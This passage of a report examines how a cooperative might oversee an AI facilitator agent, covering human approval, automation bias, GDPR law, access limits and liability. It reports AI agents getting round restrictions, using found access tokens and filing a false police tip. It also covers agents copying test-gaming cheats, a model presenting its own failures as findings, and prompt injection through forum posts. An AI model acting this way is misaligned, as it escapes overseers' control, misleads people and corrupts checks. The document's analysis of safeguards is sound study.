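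The approval rate wouldn't reveal the problem. This reviewer refuses one request in 40, an approval rate of 97.5%. A reviewer who refused one request a day at random would have the same rate but would catch an error only about once every 20 days.

### How often people approve what agents ask

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests to carry out single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless.

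In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a specially built environment and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose.

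If reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, about 1.7 of the cooperative's two daily errors would get through. A wrong task owner looks less alarming than a dangerous command, so a hurried reviewer might miss it even more often. But a member who knows the people involved could do better.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic is now replacing most approval requests with that check by default. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the check would still have let 11% through. A similar check could stop a facilitator agent from deleting the task record. To verify that a member had agreed to a task, it would also need to read the conversation.

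Many people avoid approval requests. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Experienced users still supervise, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that they approved everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, but also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Stepping in when something looks wrong may suit a programmer who is watching the agent work, but it suits a facilitator agent less well, because members are busy with something else when it sends its reminders.

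### When a person improves the result

Besides showing automation bias, people can also distrust a machine when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does in an approval step.

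The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, a small effect). On average, then, an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

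The average combines opposite results. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
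| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, the cooperative should send each request to someone who knows the work, such as a member who was at the client meeting and knows who agreed to what. A member chosen only for being free is more likely to be in the position of the people judging hotel reviews.

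Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, so reviewers may not catch more errors just because the agent gives its reasons. Human-AI combinations did worse when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) than when they created something (g = 0.19), although the gain for creative work could be due to chance. An approval button offers two fixed options, so letting reviewers rewrite the draft might work better, but the experiments didn't compare approving with rewriting.

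Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these experiments and outperform people at more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human review will lower accuracy more often than it did then. That weakens the case for using approval to catch errors, but members may also want to approve decisions because the decisions are theirs. An AI agent can't be more accurate than the members about whether they would rather spend a surplus on training or keep it in reserve. Approval serves this second purpose only if members consider the question rather than press the button without reading.

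### How oversight can protect a flawed system

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, partly because automation bias persists even after training. The people overseeing algorithms also often have many cases and little time, Green says in remarks reported by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

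The second part of the argument is that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none. It lets an agency adopt a flawed system on the grounds that somebody will catch its mistakes. When the system does harm, the agency and the system's developer can blame the overseer.

The same thing could happen in the cooperative. Members who would vote against letting an agent assign work might accept it if the mandate added "subject to human approval". If the reviewer then spent fifteen seconds on each request, the approval step would not make the agent much safer, even though members had accepted the agent because of it.

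Green proposes making the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the case for public review and approval. On a smaller scale, the cooperative could test its approval step on invented requests and show members the results before they vote on the mandate.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) looks at what happens to the overseer after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a "moral crumple zone" is a person who protects an automated system's reputation by taking the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it.

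One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

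Elish also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, and argues that the design of flight automation left the pilots in a similar position.

A reviewer who sees only "Update six tasks?" doesn't have enough information to judge the request. If one of the six updates wrongly cancels a client's repair, the log will show the reviewer's name, regardless of who is legally liable, but not that the agent's designer left the details out of the request or that the members gave one person 40 requests a day.

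### The case for oversight

A defender of oversight can reply that these examples show badly designed supervision, and that people do catch errors when they have the means. In an example from Green's own paper, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistaken scores that a risk-prediction tool gave them. They could compare the scores with information about the reported families from other sources. The results for bird pictures also support this reply.

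Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) supports a qualified version of this reply. The study, which looked at the use of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, found that three kinds of oversight were each necessary but limited: steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works and auditing the results afterwards. In the cooperative, steering would mean writing a clear mandate and restricting what the agent can change, and auditing would include the monthly check in which members correct their own entries. An approval step would then be one safeguard among several.

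Green could accept most of this, since the proposal for institutions calls for this kind of evidence. The remaining disagreement is whether organisations will keep the conditions in place once the agent is running and approval requests pile up. The Claude Code figures suggest many won't, because users who find the requests tiresome can switch them off.

### When a score counts as the decision

The same problem arises under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view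 and contest the decision.

Green criticises the word "solely" because it can let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person who does very little. The EU Court of Justice made one form of avoidance harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

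The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to people in OQ's position because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

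The ruling therefore depends on how people use a score, regardless of what the two companies call it in their contract. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that this factual finding made the score a decision.

The sums at stake can be small. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case about the same article, in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

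Most of a facilitator agent's work falls outside Article 22, because a reminder or a corrected date has no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. A score that determines a member's bonus might fall within it. If the finance circle accepted the agent's suggested bonus for 49 out of every 50 members, the circle couldn't safely assume that its signature counted as a human decision.

The SCHUFA case also differs from this one because it involved a separate agency and bank, and the Court relied partly on that separation. If the cooperative both ran the agent and set the bonus, a court would more likely ask whether the circle's review was substantial enough that the decision was not "solely" automated.

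The European Commission has proposed making it easier to automate decisions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would move away from the general ban on automated decisions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states no longer included the proposal to weaken Article 22.

### Changes that could make approval work

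The cooperative could improve its approval step in several ways, though the evidence for them is uneven.

| Change | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger requests | One careless approval lets more through | Claude Code users refused 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions |
| Reviewer's own judgement first | More time on each request | Indirect, from medical diagnosis |
| Planted errors | Some review time, and perhaps goodwill | Anthropic's test exposed lapses that approval rates can't show |
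| No approval by silence | Work waits while reviewers are away | Reasoning, without a direct test |
| Rotating reviewers | The next reviewer may know less about the work | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests |

The difference between 39% and 3% suggests that people think harder about plans. It doesn't show that they catch more errors, because users may reject a good plan when they want something else, though that is also a real decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Asking people to approve a plan therefore asks for the kind of decision they already use their judgement to make.

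After a client meeting, the agent could send one plan with all the proposed tasks, owners and dates, and mark anything it was unsure about. If this turned 40 requests into eight, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 80 minutes. The changes in each plan need to be related, because reviewers could approve a list of unrelated updates unread as easily as they could separate requests. The agent would also have to ask again before departing from the plan.

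When reviewers record their judgement first, they write down, say, who agreed to do a task before they see the agent's answer. If the two answers differ, somebody checks the conversation. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, based on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different errors, which partly cancelled out. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first is more likely to repeat its error, which reduces this benefit. The study supports recording judgements first only indirectly, because it combined diagnoses and didn't test an approval step. The method is slow, so the cooperative could keep it for decisions about money and roles, plus a small random sample of the rest.

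Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. If the cooperative planted one wrong request a day for 20 working days and the reviewer caught ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. This estimate is imprecise but would distinguish the reviewer from one who catches one error in 20. The software must stop a planted change from taking effect even if the reviewer approves it. Members should know in advance that tests will happen. They should use the results to adjust the workload, not to rank reviewers, because ranking would bring back the problems of scoring people.

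If silence counts as approval, an agent gains power as its reviewer pays less attention. Written proposals in a holacracy can also pass by silence, but only after the whole circle has had a chance to object. An agent's request may go to only one person, who could be ill. Counting silence as refusal can also cause harm. If nobody approves a reminder about the invoice export, the export may still be broken on the 14th. An unanswered request should therefore go to a second reviewer, and the log should record that the first did not answer.

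Rotating reviewers would help if they get worse as requests accumulate, as Anthropic's testers did, though the study didn't try replacing them partway through. Even fresh reviewers might miss most errors. With two wrong requests a day, reviewers who catch 17% of them would stop one about every three days, while reviewers who catch 5% would stop one every ten days. The cooperative would do better to reduce the number of requests first, then rotate the reviewing among members who know the circle concerned.

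## Permissions, wrongful actions and legal liability

Reviewers miss harmful requests, especially after reading many requests. Limiting the facilitator agent's access works even when nobody is paying attention, because an agent without access to the treasury can't empty it. The cooperative can set separate limits on five kinds of access.

| Access | Example | What an error could do | Can members undo it? | Possible limit |
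|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching tasks and chats | Give the agent private facts that it later repeats | No, once someone has seen them | No payroll files or private messages |
| Drafting | Preparing a list of tasks after a meeting | Mislead whoever accepts the draft | Yes, until someone uses it | No ability to send the draft |
| Messaging | Reminding the owner of the invoice task | Lead people to act on a false statement | Only by sending a correction | Members only |
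| Editing records | Changing a due date | Lead colleagues to plan around a wrong date | Yes, if the software keeps old versions | No deleting |
| Spending | Renewing a subscription | Lose money | Sometimes with a bank, rarely on a blockchain | Nothing, or a small fixed budget |

Some combinations of access are riskier than either kind alone. An agent that reads the finance circle's notes and also writes to clients could mention one client's discount to another.

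The software that holds the data should enforce the agent's limits. A model may misread the mandate's instruction "Never contact clients", but if the agent's account can send messages only to the 30 members, the agent can't contact a client.

### Accounts, logs and undo

The agent needs its own account. If it works through a member's account, it can open everything that member can, and its actions will appear in the log under that member's name. Members can also shut off a separate account without locking anyone out.

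Limiting an agent's permissions is harder on a blockchain. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, Algithami (2026) reviewed 317 works on connecting agents to blockchains and points out that web services usually issue credentials with a limited scope. A blockchain account instead depends on a private key, a secret number that gives anyone who has it control of the funds. Algithami distinguishes agents that only read the blockchain, those that prepare transactions for somebody else to sign, those that act under delegated authority and those that sign for themselves. A facilitator agent could do nearly all its work in the first two ways, without holding a key.

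For each action, the log should record the time, the old and new values, the text that prompted the agent, and who approved the action, if anyone did. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, and a member should read a sample of it every week.

Restoring an old version of a record doesn't reverse what people did in the meantime. Suppose the agent wrongly moves an invoice deadline from the 14th to the 24th, and a member corrects it on the 16th, after the call with the client. The log should also show who received the wrong date, so that somebody can tell them.

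### Limits on treasury money

A daily spending limit doesn't cap the total an agent can waste before someone notices. At $50 a day, an agent that pays for something useless can waste $350 if the finance circle checks every week, but $3,000 if nobody checks for 60 days. A fixed budget of $350 that refills only after a member has reviewed the payments would cap the loss at that amount, even if everyone forgot to check.

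Delaying execution, as many DAOs do with queues, gives people time to cancel a payment. The cooperative should count the delay in working days, because a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening could end before anyone is back at work.

For larger sums, a treasury can require several human signatures, for example from any three of five signers. Suppose each signer has a 20% chance of approving a particular bad payment, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three approve it is

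10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If all five rely on the same summary from the agent, their mistakes are no longer independent. In the worst case, they all approve or all refuse, and the chance is 20% again. Signers should check the recipient and the amount against the original invoice. The agent can collect the documents and remind people to sign, but should not be a signer.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

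A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. A ticket or forum post may contain an instruction to the agent, and the agent may follow it as if it came from a member with authority. Researchers call this prompt injection. Anyone who can write something the agent will read can attempt it, even without access to the agent's account.

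Open organisations are more exposed than most. Many DAO forums accept posts from strangers using pseudonyms, some of whom want money from the treasury, and an agent that summarises the forum has to read their posts. The DAO may also publish the agent's mandate so that members can examine it, but outsiders can then see what the agent can do. The cooperative is less exposed, but its agent still reads tickets and emails from clients.

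Algithami concludes that agents with tools need input validation, isolation from other systems and human oversight. An agent that reads public posts could have permission only to write summaries. A separate program could handle changes to the record and accept requests only from members' own accounts, so a post that merely appeared to come from the finance circle couldn't change anything. A hidden instruction in a post could still distort a summary, which is another reason to link each line to its source, but it couldn't move money because the agent would have no way to do so.

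### The false police tip

Agents can also do harm when nobody is trying to mislead them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action Claude should not have taken on real servers and websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool.

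In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder with a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. Its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists what they did prohibit: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive.

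Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. No investigator had received it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The evidence was in Anthropic's own test logs throughout, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing old transcripts and left scenarios it considered lower-risk, including this one, until last.

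In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Anthropic considers the incidents' impact minimal, but it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

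These cases show that such actions can happen, but not how often they do. Anthropic's test also sent the model to random websites, which no facilitator agent needs to visit. An agent that can only message members and edit a task list could not have filed the tip. But it could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. For example, it might fill a gap in the record with a plausible statement that a client has approved a delay, and a colleague reading it could not tell that the agent wrote it as an example.

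The incidents also support some of the limits above. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee every action that should be forbidden. An agent that prepares messages for approval shouldn't be able to send them, since it may misjudge which step is the last. Passwords and tokens shouldn't be in files the agent can read, because a persistent agent may use them.

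### Agents that copy each other's cheating

The cooperative may eventually have AI agents do tasks as well as track them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether such agents learn to cheat from one another.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognising the test and returning the answer it expected, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most versions, a label marked each program as accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if it had not.

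The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
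| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw them cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Labeling a cheat as accepted may act as permission, which would explain why an accepted cheat spread most. Agents also see a method that works in the record, which would explain why rejected cheats spread too.

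Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat was accepted in the record. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after a warning in the team chat, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

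Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. An organisation should therefore test its chosen model in its own setting.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results imply little about a single agent that sends reminders, which has no test to pass and no teammates to copy. They matter more if that agent also keeps the record that other agents consult. Suppose a coding agent changes the invoice export to produce only the one row that the test checks. If the facilitator agent marks the task as done because the test passed, that could encourage the next coding agent to cheat the same way. The facilitator should record only that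 the test passed, and a person should open an invoice before marking the task as done.

Vaid's results suggest that rejecting a discovered cheat is not enough. Removing it from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test that. The cooperative could keep the evidence in a log that people can read but other agents can't.

### Who pays for the harm

Suppose the cooperative's agent misreads a chat and tells a supplier that a client is insolvent. The supplier cancels the client's order, and the client wants compensation. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the client can't sue it. The client would probably sue the cooperative, which chose the agent and let it write to outsiders, and might also sue a member who set the agent up carelessly. The cooperative could try to recover the cost from the software vendor, if their contract allows it.

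The members' personal liability depends on the organisation's legal form. If the cooperative has registered as a company with limited liability, they normally risk only what they have put in. Many DAOs began without registering, and a court may treat people who run an unregistered business together as a general partnership, in which each partner can be personally liable for the whole debt.

In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The founders had transferred the platform from their company to the DAO. The CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association made up of the token holders who had voted, and it delivered the court papers through the DAO's help chat and forum. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 a federal court in California ruled against it by default, fined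 it $643,542 and ordered its website to shut down. The founders and their company had settled separately for $250,000.

The judgment was against the DAO, not against each voter. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to defining members by whether they had voted, partly because it would discourage people from taking part. If voting makes a token holder a member, an AI delegate that votes on every proposal might make its owner a member even if the owner has read none of them. No court decided this question in the Ooki case.

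The Lido case extended the risk to investors. Lido lets people earn rewards for helping to secure Ethereum. Andrew Samuels, who lost money on its tokens, sued Lido DAO and four investment firms, arguing that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let claims go ahead on the basis that the DAO could be a general partnership. The judge found that Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly could plausibly be partners because of their alleged part in running it, but dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures. At this early stage, the judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, not whether the firms were liable.

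Wyoming offers DAOs a way to avoid this uncertainty. It has let them register as limited liability companies since 2021, and a 2024 law added the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups with a nonprofit purpose. Such an association can own property, sign contracts, appear in court, earn money and pay people for their work, but it can't distribute profits as dividends. Members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members, although they remain liable for their own wrongdoing. The association must have at least 100 members, so the 30-member cooperative would be too small to form one.

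### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Wyoming's law protects the people in an organisation. A draft law in Delaware would go further and let an AI agent be the legal manager of a company. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) illustrates what such a manager might do with the example of a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, orders stock and hires staff.

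The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Each AIC would have one owner, called its member, and an AI agent that manages the business "without routine human supervision". An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. If it lost its agent, the owner would have to run the company and appoint another agent within 30 days.

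AICs would exist only inside a 30-month trial, with each test lasting up to 24 months. A committee with ten voting members, including Delaware's Secretary of State and Attorney General, would choose the participants. With the responsible agency's agreement, it could exempt them from some state rules, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law. Participants would have to be able to shut down their agent, and the Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately. An AIC could test its service only with other organisations, not individual customers, and would have to tell those organisations about the trial first.

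Spotlight Delaware reports that the attraction for a company that joins is the liability shield. The owner would not be liable for the AIC's debts merely because it owned the AIC. It also would not be liable for the AIC's actions merely because it controlled the AIC, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The requirements for adequate capitalisation include being able to pay its debts and holding a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State. The owner would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

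The draft would also make it easier to hold the company itself liable. A court would presume that the agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that the company knew whatever the agent could work out from its training and abilities. Without the presumption of intent, a company might argue that software can't intend anything.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal identity for agents gives responsibility and damages "a defined target". John Nay runs Norm Ai, an AI company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would chair the committee. Their argument is strongest for agents that nobody can trace to an owner. It is weaker where a known company already runs the agent, because victims can already seek damages from that company, and an AIC could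 replace it as the target with an entity that has less money.

It is hard to tell from the draft how much less. One provision protects the owner from the AIC's debts. Another requires the owner to keep adding money so that the company's assets exceed its liabilities, and lets creditors enforce that duty. If an AIC with $100,000 owed a victim $1 million, the second provision might make the owner cover the difference, which would remove much of the protection. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor quoted in TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), thinks the protection is too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

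The secrecy provisions are another concern. Records that companies submit to the committee, including their test reports, would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. The state could share them with other agencies and a grand jury, and the committee would have to publish a final report, but the public might not learn of a particular failure until then, if at all. Companies would have no right to challenge the committee's decisions in court. The false police tip took 72 days to come to light inside the company that caused it, so it seems unwise to reduce outside scrutiny.

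On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature, and Spotlight Delaware expected that to happen in 2027.

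A facilitator agent without an office is in a very different position.

| | Facilitator agent | AI manager of an AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The upkeep listed in its mandate | Running the business |
| Treasury | Members decide | The agent decides, within the company's purpose |
| Liability for harm | The organisation, and sometimes its members | The company, and its owner in some cases |
| Who can stop it | The members | The owner, state officials or a court |
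| Who sees the records | The members | The owner and regulators |

Outsiders may think the agent holds an office even when it doesn't. If it regularly tells clients when work will be ready and the cooperative always honours those dates, a client could reasonably believe that the agent speaks for the cooperative, and a court might agree. The agent's mandate should therefore bar it from offering prices, dates or refunds to outsiders, and a member should send any message that makes a promise.

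## Where to divide support from decision

Access limits keep a facilitator agent away from the treasury and from clients, but members still have to choose which of the remaining actions it may take alone. Laws, experiments and proposals for working with AI suggest five reasons to keep a decision with people:

1. Members could not easily undo it.
2. It affects somebody's rights or income.
3. It depends on things nobody has written down.
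4. It sets one value against another.
5. Somebody must answer for it.

Any one of these is reason enough to involve a person. The cooperative shouldn't combine them into a score, because a bonus that members could correct next month still affects someone's ability to pay rent this month.

### A hard case for each test

People can undo a mistake only if someone notices it. Suppose the agent archives forum threads after a month without posts. Anyone can reopen a thread with one click, but if it holds a half-written proposal from a member on parental leave, nobody may remember it until after the budget vote. Archiving passes the reversibility test only if the agent also posts a weekly list of what it has archived.

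Small scheduling choices can add up to a large effect on income. If the cooperative pays $150 for each weekend support shift and the agent picks who works it, the agent allocates $7,800 a year. If it usually offers the shift to whoever answers fastest, most of that money could go to three or four people. Members could decide how to share the income by voting once for a rotation, which ordinary software could then apply each week.

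Unwritten context is hard to test for because the agent can't detect what is missing from its records. Everyone in the infrastructure circle may know that a colleague's father has just died, while the agent's records show only a task that is nine days late. Telling the agent would put private news in the record. A button that lets any member pause reminders to a colleague without giving a reason would work better.

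Sorting a list of repairs can look like a clerical task but involve a conflict of values. For example, one fault may delay invoices by a day for 40 small clients, while another stops one large client from invoicing at all. An agent that sorts repairs "by urgency" has to judge which problem is worse, and sorting by revenue would favour whoever pays most. The agent can show both orders and leave the choice to the Circle Lead.

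For high-stakes decisions, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes that AI only recommend, with evidence, while a person decides and carries the moral liability. This is difficult when nobody is available. If money starts leaving the treasury for an unknown address at 3 a.m., waiting for someone to wake up could empty the treasury, but freezing payments by mistake could leave suppliers unpaid. Members can settle this beforehand by letting the agent freeze payments but not release them, and by naming a member who is accountable for that rule.

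### Three ways to plan the same project

The clearest test of the unwritten-context problem comes from sprint planning, where a software team decides what to do in its next short period of work. In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026) had three teams at a digital agency build the same web page for a client. Each team had six people with similar experience and worked for three two-week sprints.

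One team carried out a plan that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written without the team's help, and another planned without AI. For the third, Claude drafted the task list, the forecast and a list of risks. The team then met to check these drafts and had to look for risks that Claude had missed. During the second sprint, the client asked every team to replace an animation library with custom code.

| Measure | AI only | People only | Mixed |
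|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 23 minutes | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Risks written down beforehand | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk capture | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Time to recover from the client's change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Total cost | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

Risk capture is the percentage of actual problems that the plan had listed. The percentages correspond to 4 of 11, 11 of 14 and 13 of 15 problems.

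The AI-only team lost the most time to a styling framework that Claude had chosen, which didn't work with the components the client had specified. It discovered this late and spent 7.2 hours on repairs. The people-only team had foreseen the risk and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it, but overlooked that a software interface was being retired. Caraeni and colleagues think Claude's list made the mixed team consider more kinds of risk, while having to look for omissions kept the team from simply accepting the list. The mixed team also found old style rules in the client's template that neither of the other plans mentioned.

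The experiment's serious weakness is that it had only one team per method, so the third team may just have been better. The significance tests treat each team's three sprints as separate observations, but that can't distinguish the method's effect from the team's. Caraeni and colleagues also designed the mixed method after seeing the results of the other two, so they could address the failures they had just seen. They call their evidence preliminary.

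Some of the numbers are doubtful too. The breakdown by type of risk shows the mixed team at 100% in all four categories, which doesn't fit its overall 86.7%. The cost figures use one person's hourly rate for planning time. If all six people attended a meeting that lasted the 1.8 hours, mixed planning cost about 11% more than AI-only planning, rather than the published 1%.

It is also unclear how much of the AI-only result reflects poor judgement. Many of the missed problems depended on facts about the client's systems, and a model that could inspect those systems might have found some of them. The study is more useful as a detailed case than as a measure of how much better mixed planning is.

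Caraeni and colleagues turn their findings into a four-part scheme that sorts planning tasks by how much calculation they need and how much they depend on unwritten knowledge.

| | Little unwritten knowledge | Much unwritten knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Much calculation | AI produces and a person confirms, as in forecasting a team's speed | A person frames the problem and AI models the effects, as in a change of scope |
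| Little calculation | AI does it alone, as in status reports | People lead and AI supplies a first list, as in finding risks |

The scheme understates the risk of status reports, which it describes as carrying "no cognitive risk". DevNous logged complaints about a bug as progress on it, and colleagues could base their plans on an error like that. The scheme also leaves out values and accountability. Removing someone from a role needs little calculation and much unwritten knowledge, so the scheme would group it with listing a project's risks.

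### Current models on real work

Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so the line between support and decision might have moved. Epoch AI, a research group, tests this by giving models tasks that its own staff do and grading the results as it would an employee's. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met that standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

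*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round in October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of their results if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean a model can take over two-thirds of the work. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

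A facilitator agent could make the same kind of mistake. If it lost access to the product circle's chat, it might report that the circle had stopped working.

The line between support and decision moves one task at a time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This evidence all comes from research work at one organisation, and none of it tests whether a model can choose between members' competing values.

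### Clerks and advisers

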